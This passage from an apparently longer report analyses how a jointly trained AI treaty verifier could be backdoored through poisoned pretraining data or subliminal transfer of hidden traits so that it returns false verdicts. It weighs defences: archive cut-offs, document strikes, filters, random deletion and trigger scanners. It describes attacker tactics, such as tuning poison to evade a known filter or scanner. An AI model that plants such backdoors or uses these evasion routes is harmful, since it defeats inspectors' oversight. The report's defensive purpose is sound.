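| File path, 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| File path, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
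| Rare characters, 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare characters, 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare characters, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The attack's success rate was low after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned to act as an agent. When fine-tuning taught it to, the backdoor became usable along with the model's other skills. Ordinary testing did not reveal the backdoor. The 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks with poison and 58.3% without, and on prompts without the trigger the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

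The higher success rates are more relevant than the single-attempt rate, which was 51% for the largest model and the file-path trigger. Although a host gets only one verdict, it can rehearse on its own copy of the verifier until the trigger works. If the inspection machine is deterministic, it will give the same verdict.

The attack's success also depended on the seed. At 1.7 billion weights, the final success rate for the file-path trigger ranged from 24% to 84% across the three seeds. Drawing the seed jointly after the freeze would keep an attacker from choosing a favorable one, but this would help less at 4 billion weights, where even the worst seed gave a success rate of 88%.

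This experiment used half a million poisoned documents, which is its main weakness as a warning to states. With only 2,500, the rare-character trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. So the number needed for a false verdict could be from a few hundred to several hundred thousand. Even half a million documents would be only 0.15% of Open-1B's corpus.

It is also unclear whether larger models are at greater risk. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor got stronger with size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with a poison that had no trigger and made models favour one company over a rival. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model (65 million weights) kept about 40% of the bias, while the two largest (709 million and 1.3 billion) kept less than 15%. Fine-tuning may weaken a general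 bias more easily than a backdoor, since clean examples rarely contain the backdoor's trigger.

The German backdoor faded when the model was trained directly on the correct behaviour, whereas Hu and colleagues' clean data didn't target the planted command. This suggests that, as a simple precaution, the states could fine-tune their verifier on many varied examples of real violations with the verdict "violation". Nobody has tested this against a trigger for false verdicts.

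### Admitting only old text

Neither state has to bring poison to the negotiations. It can post the text online and wait for someone to collect it.

Graf and colleagues estimated how much text from public comment sections would end up in a training corpus. They found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. Simulated insertions survived text extraction 72% of the time, and 5.5% of those then got through the filters that remove low-quality pages:

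$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to post about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, which is feasible with automation. About 80% of Open-1B's corpus comes from the web.

The states could admit only text archived before the talks began, since a state couldn't have written poison for a verifier it had never thought of. The cut-off should probably come before September 2025, when a speech by President Trump alerted every government to a possible AI verification system. Excluding later text shouldn't do much harm to a model that reads laboratory records, and the states could add recent biology papers after closer checks.

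The archive has to contain the text itself, because some public datasets list only web addresses, and Graf and colleagues describe earlier work in which attackers could buy expired addresses and put new text there. The states also need evidence that nobody has edited the archive since the cut-off, such as a hash published at the time or matching copies in both countries.

An intelligence service might have planted general-purpose poison years ago, expecting that somebody would train something important on the web. The service would have had to guess what the verifier would read and which words it would use for its verdict. This would make the attack harder, though Hu and colleagues' attack worked without any knowledge of the later training stages. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing snapshots of the same page over time and treating comments that appear between them as suspect, but removing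 all comments would be simpler.

### Letting each state strike documents

Each state could also have the right to strike any document without giving a reason. This suits rivals because neither has to prove that a document is poisoned or reveal how it chose which documents to strike. But each state would still have to find the poisoned documents in a corpus too large for people to read.

AI models can read the corpus much faster. Reading takes about a third as many operations per token as training. At the chip speed and rental price assumed in the cost estimates above, a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Flash could read the whole corpus for roughly $24,000. Reading the 32 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used would cost about $1.7 million.

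How much such a scan would catch is uncertain, as results vary enormously with the method and the kind of data:

- *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for collections of images with captions. Over 19 poisoned collections, it caught 98.4% of the poison on average and wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean examples.
- *GradSentry* (2026) reports catching every poisoned example in several fine-tuning datasets, though in some tests it raised more false alarms than a rival method.
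- *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a standard filter that looks for unusually unpredictable text. With false alarms capped at 5%, it caught between none and 2.8% of the poison, because the poisoned examples were more predictable than the clean ones.
- *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that monitoring the dataset could identify poisoned examples even when they were rare, but "rare" there meant about 3% of the data. In the joint corpus it could mean one in a million.

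None of these tests involved finding a few hundred poisoned documents among hundreds of millions. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* still lists efficient, reliable filtering as an open problem. Searching for suspicious phrases can also fail completely, since *Winter Soldier* (2025) trained a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appeared in the training data.

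False alarms matter less here than in most security work because the states could delete every document a filter flagged. A filter as good as TraceGuard's, if one existed for web text, would wrongly flag about 18 million of Open-1B's documents. The problem would be the poisoned documents it missed. If an attacker planted 250, about four would remain after filtering, but an attacker who planted 15,625 could expect 250 to remain.

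A shared filter would be easier to evade than a private one. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that outsiders can't control whether their poisoned documents survive filtering, while insiders can study the filters and write data to evade them. Both states would be insiders to any filter they designed together. Each should therefore also scan the corpus with its own model and keep the method secret, so that its rival can't test poisoned documents against it.

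The right to strike documents from the corpus creates a new way to cheat. A host could remove the scientific literature on a pathogen it was secretly working with, so that the verifier wouldn't recognise the work. The states could limit this by capping the number of documents struck on each subject and testing a trial model on agreed examples from every field the treaty covers.

### Why random removal doesn't help much

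Suppose the states agree to delete half the documents after the freeze, chosen by a joint random draw. An attacker who planted 250 poisoned documents would have about 125 left. That is between the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment and the 250 that worked.

But the attacker can plant twice as many. If it plants $n$ documents and the states keep a fraction $q$ of the corpus, about $qn$ remain. When the states keep half, planting 500 leaves 250 on average, and planting 560 leaves at least 250 in 99.5% of draws.

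The table shows how many documents an attacker would have to plant for an average of 250 to remain. The filter catches 98.4% of poisoned documents, and the last row assumes that its misses are unrelated to the random draw.

| Defence | Documents planted | Share of Open-1B's corpus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 0.00008% |
| Delete half at random | 500 | 0.00015% |
| Delete 90% at random | 2,500 | 0.00075% |
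| Filter | 15,625 | 0.0047% |
| Filter, then delete half at random | 31,250 | 0.0094% |

Deleting 90% of the corpus would hurt the states far more than the attacker, who would only have to produce another 2,250 documents to compensate. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of one kind of poison, which looks harmless to any reader, depends on its share of the corpus rather than the number of poisoned documents. Random deletion leaves that share unchanged, so it would do nothing against this kind of poison.

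Random removal works better against an attacker who couldn't have anticipated it. If the archive rule has already fixed the amount of poison, and a state planted just enough for the full corpus, randomly deleting 60% of the corpus would leave about 100 poisoned documents. But a state that planted poison years in advance would probably have planted more than the minimum.

### How small the corpus could get

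A common rule of thumb is that a given amount of computing produces the best model when the training set has about 20 tokens per weight. For a model of Open-1B's size, that is 32 billion tokens, or 7% of its corpus. By this rule, the states could discard 90% of the text and still have enough.

The rule is about using computing efficiently, though, and doesn't predict whether the model will be any good. Open-1B trained on more than 12 times that many tokens and is still too weak to serve as a verifier.

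The training record in *OPEN-1B* gives a better idea of how much the amount of data matters. The model's error on text kept out of training fell from 2.78 after 50 billion tokens to 2.70 after 100 billion, 2.63 after 200 billion and 2.58 after 400 billion. Halving the data from 400 billion tokens thus raised the error by about 0.05, and cutting it to an eighth raised it by 0.20, about the same as the gap between the 8-bit and 16-bit versions. (The true increases are probably somewhat smaller, because a run planned to stop at 50 billion tokens would have used step sizes suited to that length.) So the states could halve the corpus without much harm, but cutting it by seven-eighths would noticeably weaken a model that is already weak. Repeating a smaller corpus several times during training would make up for some of this, but it would also repeat any poisoned documents left in the corpus.

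If the states shrink the corpus, they should choose sources they can check. The science and mathematics part of Open-1B's corpus has 36 billion tokens in 5.3 million documents, just enough for a model of that size by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. At 250 words a minute, a thousand people could read it in about a year. A verifier trained only on this text would learn science and mathematics but very little about how a laboratory orders supplies or words its emails, so the states would need to add other well-documented material, such as old books, patents and court records.

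A capable verifier would need far more text than people could read. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was trained on about 113 tokens of text per weight. Even at 20 tokens per weight, a model that size would need almost 6 trillion tokens, which a thousand people would take well over a century to read.

The fine-tuning set, however, is small enough for people to check every example. Hu and colleagues used about 150,000 examples, which seven people could check in a year at five minutes each. A set several times larger would still be manageable. Checking every example is also most worthwhile here, because a few dozen poisoned ones can be enough to compromise the model.

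### Searching the trained model for a trigger

The states can also look for a backdoor after training. Microsoft's scanner prompts a model to repeat text it has memorised, which may include the poisoned text. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

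This depends on the poison showing up in the text the model generates. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a backdoor of its own by having the model write 512 passages without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues tried a more direct approach, testing about 24,000 candidate strings on each model to see which ones changed its behaviour. This found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but they had included the real trigger among the candidates. Three methods that had to search for the trigger without being given it never found it, and kept finding other strings that also made the model misbehave. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

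Some of the best results come from comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the original test wrongly flagged two of six clean models when the training settings changed. A corrected version flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of how the weights had changed. In a small trial on each of two models, it correctly described all nine backdoors and flagged none of 27 clean updates, but in a larger experiment it had seven misses and twelve false alarms.

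These methods would suit the verifier's fine-tuning stage, because both states have the weights from before and after it. They don't help with pretraining, which starts from random weights, so there is no clean model for comparison.

A state that plans to cheat could run any agreed scanner on its own trial models and plant only poison that the scanner fails to detect.

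## Hidden traits in harmless-looking data: subliminal learning

Filters and human readers check documents for signs of poisoning, but text written by an AI model may change a model trained on it without containing any. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model trained on number sequences written by another model can acquire that model's preferences, even though the numbers don't refer to them. They called this subliminal learning. If a joint corpus contained such text, both states' verifiers would acquire the same trait, and their hashes would still match.

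### Numbers from a model that loves owls

The experiment uses two copies of one model, called the teacher and the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual steps:

1. Researchers give the teacher a standing instruction, known as a system prompt, to love a certain animal, such as owls.
2. They ask it to continue thousands of short lists of numbers.
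3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and ask it to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal, but how often depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. The student named the cat 87% of the time with one method and only 3% with another. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the training data was code or written-out reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was harmful behaviour instead of a favourite animal.

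Several controls suggest that the numbers carry no readable message. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report that Cloud and colleagues asked other models to judge the data and placed examples in a model's prompt, but neither method revealed the trait. Shuffling the numbers among the answers sharply weakened the effect, so it seemed to depend more on their order than on a few particular numbers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model did not acquire the preference.

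In the control that matters most to the two states, GPT-4.1 generated the numbers and a Qwen model was trained on them. The preference for owls didn't transfer between these different models.

### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small image network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and a few spare outputs. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits, and its training ignored the spare outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It could then recognize digits far better than chance, although its training included no digit images or labels.

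Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain how this can happen. In simplified form, suppose that training moves the teacher's weights a small distance $\Delta$ from the shared start. Its outputs on an input $x$ then change by about $J(x)\Delta$, where $J(x)$ is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student takes one training step towards those outputs, its own weights change by

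$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J(x)^{\top} J(x)\,\Delta$$

To see whether this step goes the teacher's way, multiply the two changes weight by weight and add up the results. A positive total means that they point in broadly the same direction:

$$\Delta \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\,\lVert J(x)\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap between the student's update and the teacher's is a square, which can't be negative, so copying the teacher on any input, even noise, never moves the student in the opposite direction. It usually moves the student towards the teacher's weights, and so towards the teacher's other behaviour too.

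A student that starts from different weights has a different table, and most of the gap between its outputs and the teacher's is unrelated to $\Delta$, so the total can be negative. The argument also assumes small changes, so the guarantee weakens over a long training run, although Li and colleagues show that part of the pull remains. In their image experiments, transfer required the student and teacher to start from the same weights.

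Language models seem to work in a similar way. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the system prompt shifts the teacher's internal numbers in roughly one direction, and that the student learns nearly the same shift. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. But these directions are largely specific to each model. Applying OLMo's directions made OLMo worse at predicting number lists that Qwen had written.

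Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the signal passes through accidental quirks of the weights or through meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights, then used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The noise should obscure meaningful associations, but it made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They conclude that accidental quirks play a key role, and that the teacher and student must therefore start with the same weights.

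### Is it only an artifact of LoRA?

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaked at an intermediate rank, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. Transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights.

They also found that the effect depended heavily on the system prompt. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% without a system prompt. They concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a stable way to pass on behaviour.

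Feng and colleagues traced the peak to Nief's group using the same step size for every rank, even though small add-ons need larger steps. When Feng's group tuned the step size for each rank, the smallest add-ons gave the strongest transfer. Training all the weights also produced strong transfer once there were 500,000 different lists, but repeating a small set many times was much less effective.

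The later result matters more for a verifier, because pretraining changes every weight and uses a huge amount of varied text. It also makes small trial runs less reassuring, because the same data can look harmless in a trial and pass on a trait in the full run. The states would therefore have to test suspect data under the settings they intend to use.

Testing for one suspected preference could miss the effect too. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) compared 30 traits at a time across five models. In 678 of 900 cases, another trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald raised the student's preference for green more than for emerald. The teacher and student always came from the same base model, so these experiments don't address transfer between unrelated models.

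### From owls to backdoors

A hidden rule might do harm in a verifier, though a fondness for owls would not. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then had it write lists of numbers, which contained no names or French, and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The second copy answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names.

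That student learned from the numbers and from the probabilities the teacher assigned to the 32 most likely next tokens, which an ordinary text corpus doesn't contain. Dubiński and colleagues also transferred the backdoor through the numbers alone, but this required 4.5 million lists and a teacher whose internal numbers they had steered directly. A rule that turns "violation" into "compliant" would be a similar backdoor, though nobody appears to have tried to transfer one this way.

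### Transfer between unrelated models

Tang and colleagues tested directly whether the student needs to share the teacher's start. They used small models whose makers had trained several versions, with different starting weights or a different order of data. The table shows how many students were more likely to name the teacher's animal than every control student, and by how many percentage points. All the models are versions of Pythia with 160 million weights, except in the last row.

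| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
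| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

Even the weakest rows contain far more successes than chance would produce. So the effect doesn't require a shared start, but it is usually tiny without one. The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the student's general use of language got worse.

This may be partly because some of the signal is simpler than the original experiments suggested. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number appeared. Between copies of the same model, this kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5 to 36% in OLMo.

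Starting from the same model mattered much less when the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. The two states should therefore avoid training the verifier on another model's probabilities, even if the verifier starts from fresh weights.

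### What readers and filters miss

Ordinary prose can transfer a preference from one model to an unrelated one more strongly than numbers do. Draganov and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 to favour a particular subject, collected its answers to everyday requests, and filtered out every answer that seemed to hint at the subject. After training on the answers Gemma 3 wrote when told to favour the United Kingdom, GPT-4.1 named it as its favourite country about half the time. A further filter, which was given the subject and the method, flagged less than 6% of the answers, and the preference still transferred. It also transferred when another model reworded every answer.

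This kind of transfer probably works through meaning after all. One answer that the filter caught mentions "bin liners", which Americans call trash bags. Any model trained on enough English text can associate such wording with Britain, whatever its starting weights. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and models could often identify the preference by reading the data. This doesn't necessarily contradict the filters' failure, since a reader might notice that thousands of answers sound British without being able to say which ones to delete.

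Training can even pass on a trait through text that nobody wrote for that purpose. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a small model to select, from 740,000 existing pairs of better and worse answers, the 25,000 that best fitted an instruction to flatter the user. Training on these pairs made several unrelated models more likely to flatter, although the pairs don't look related to the instruction.

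This makes the right to strike documents from the joint corpus risky, because a state could use it to shape what remains as well as to remove poison. The experiment kept only about 3% of the pairs, so a cap on strikes would make this method much weaker. The states should also be wary of letting either side supply the model that filters the corpus for quality, since that model selects far more of the text than the strikes do.

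The same researchers offer the most promising way to inspect such data. Their method, SALVE, searches for the system prompt $s$ that makes the recorded answers $y_i$ to the requests $x_i$ most probable:

$$\min_s\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, s)$$

A proof shows that, under ideal conditions, no prompt fits the data better than the one that produced it. Searching all possible sentences isn't feasible, so SALVE tunes a block of numbers that stands in for the prompt, asks the model to put it into words, and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. On number lists from teacher models that favored a particular animal, it identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It often succeeded even with data that had no effect on a student model.

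Each state could run SALVE privately on any model-written part of the corpus. But the tests of SALVE used data built to contain a hidden trait, and a single prompt may describe only the strongest influence on a dataset. SALVE could easily miss a weak trait in a small part of a large corpus.

### Fresh starting weights or a public base model

If the states draw the seed only after freezing the data, nobody choosing the text can know the verifier's starting weights. A rival could train its own model on the same corpus with a different seed and use it as a teacher. This case matches the table row with different starting weights and a different data order, where 19% of students beat the controls and their median gain was 0.8 points.

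None of these experiments pretrained a language model from scratch on text with a hidden trait, so the protection is plausible but untested. A verifier is also unlikely to pick up much early in its training. Tang and colleagues found that a Pythia model 2,000 steps into a 143,000-step run acquired almost nothing from fully trained teachers, even when it learned from their probabilities. Model-written text later in the run could have more effect.

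The protection ends after pretraining, when both states hold the same pretrained weights and fine-tuning starts from them. If the states choose the fine-tuning examples at that stage, either one could give its copy a hidden trait, have it write ordinary-looking laboratory records, and offer them for the joint set. People could check every record and find nothing wrong. The teacher and student would start from the same weights, as in the experiments with the strongest transfer. A new seed wouldn't help, because it changes the order of the examples but not the pretrained weights.

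The states can avoid this by freezing the fine-tuning examples before they draw the first seed, or by using only examples that people wrote. Laboratory records with agreed verdicts would meet the second condition if they predate language models.

Starting from a public model exposes the verifier to the same attack for longer. Anyone can download the model, give a copy a hidden trait and prepare data for months before the freeze. Using a public model would save the cost of two pretraining runs, but the two governments could reasonably pay that to keep an attacker from having the same starting weights. If they do use a public model, they should keep all model-written text from outside sources out of the fine-tuning set.

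### Doing without model-written text

A cut-off in September 2025 would keep out poison written for this verifier, but it would admit nearly three years of text from ChatGPT and its competitors. A cut-off before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would exclude most model-written text, but the verifier would also lose recent human writing. The states would then have to check whether a model had helped write any newer papers they added.

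It is hard to estimate how much this would reduce a model's capability. Feng and colleagues point out that models now write training data, filter pretraining text, label preferences and judge answers. Hadley and Gultepe say synthetic data is becoming central to training leading models. Neither paper measures how much of the training data is synthetic or how much worse a model would be without it. The loss would probably be greatest in post-training, where reinforcement learning uses answers the model itself wrote.

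The states can still use some model-written text, because the risk depends on who controlled the model that wrote it. During a joint run, the agreed data, code and seed determine the verifier's own answers, so each state can reproduce them and neither has had a chance to add a private instruction. Reinforcement learning on those answers gives a rival no new way to tamper with the verifier, as long as fixed rules or another jointly trained model do the grading. The states could also jointly train a teacher model to write practice problems or summaries for the verifier. Any poison in the teacher's training data could pass to the verifier through that text, so that data would need the same checks as the verifier's.

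A joint teacher could not supply the skills of a stronger commercial model. If the verifier proved too weak without them, the states could add small amounts of text written by many different outside models to the pretraining data. This should limit the influence of any one model, because Draganov and colleagues found that transfer depended on the share of affected text. Their experiments covered only fine-tuning, so the safe amount for pretraining is unknown.
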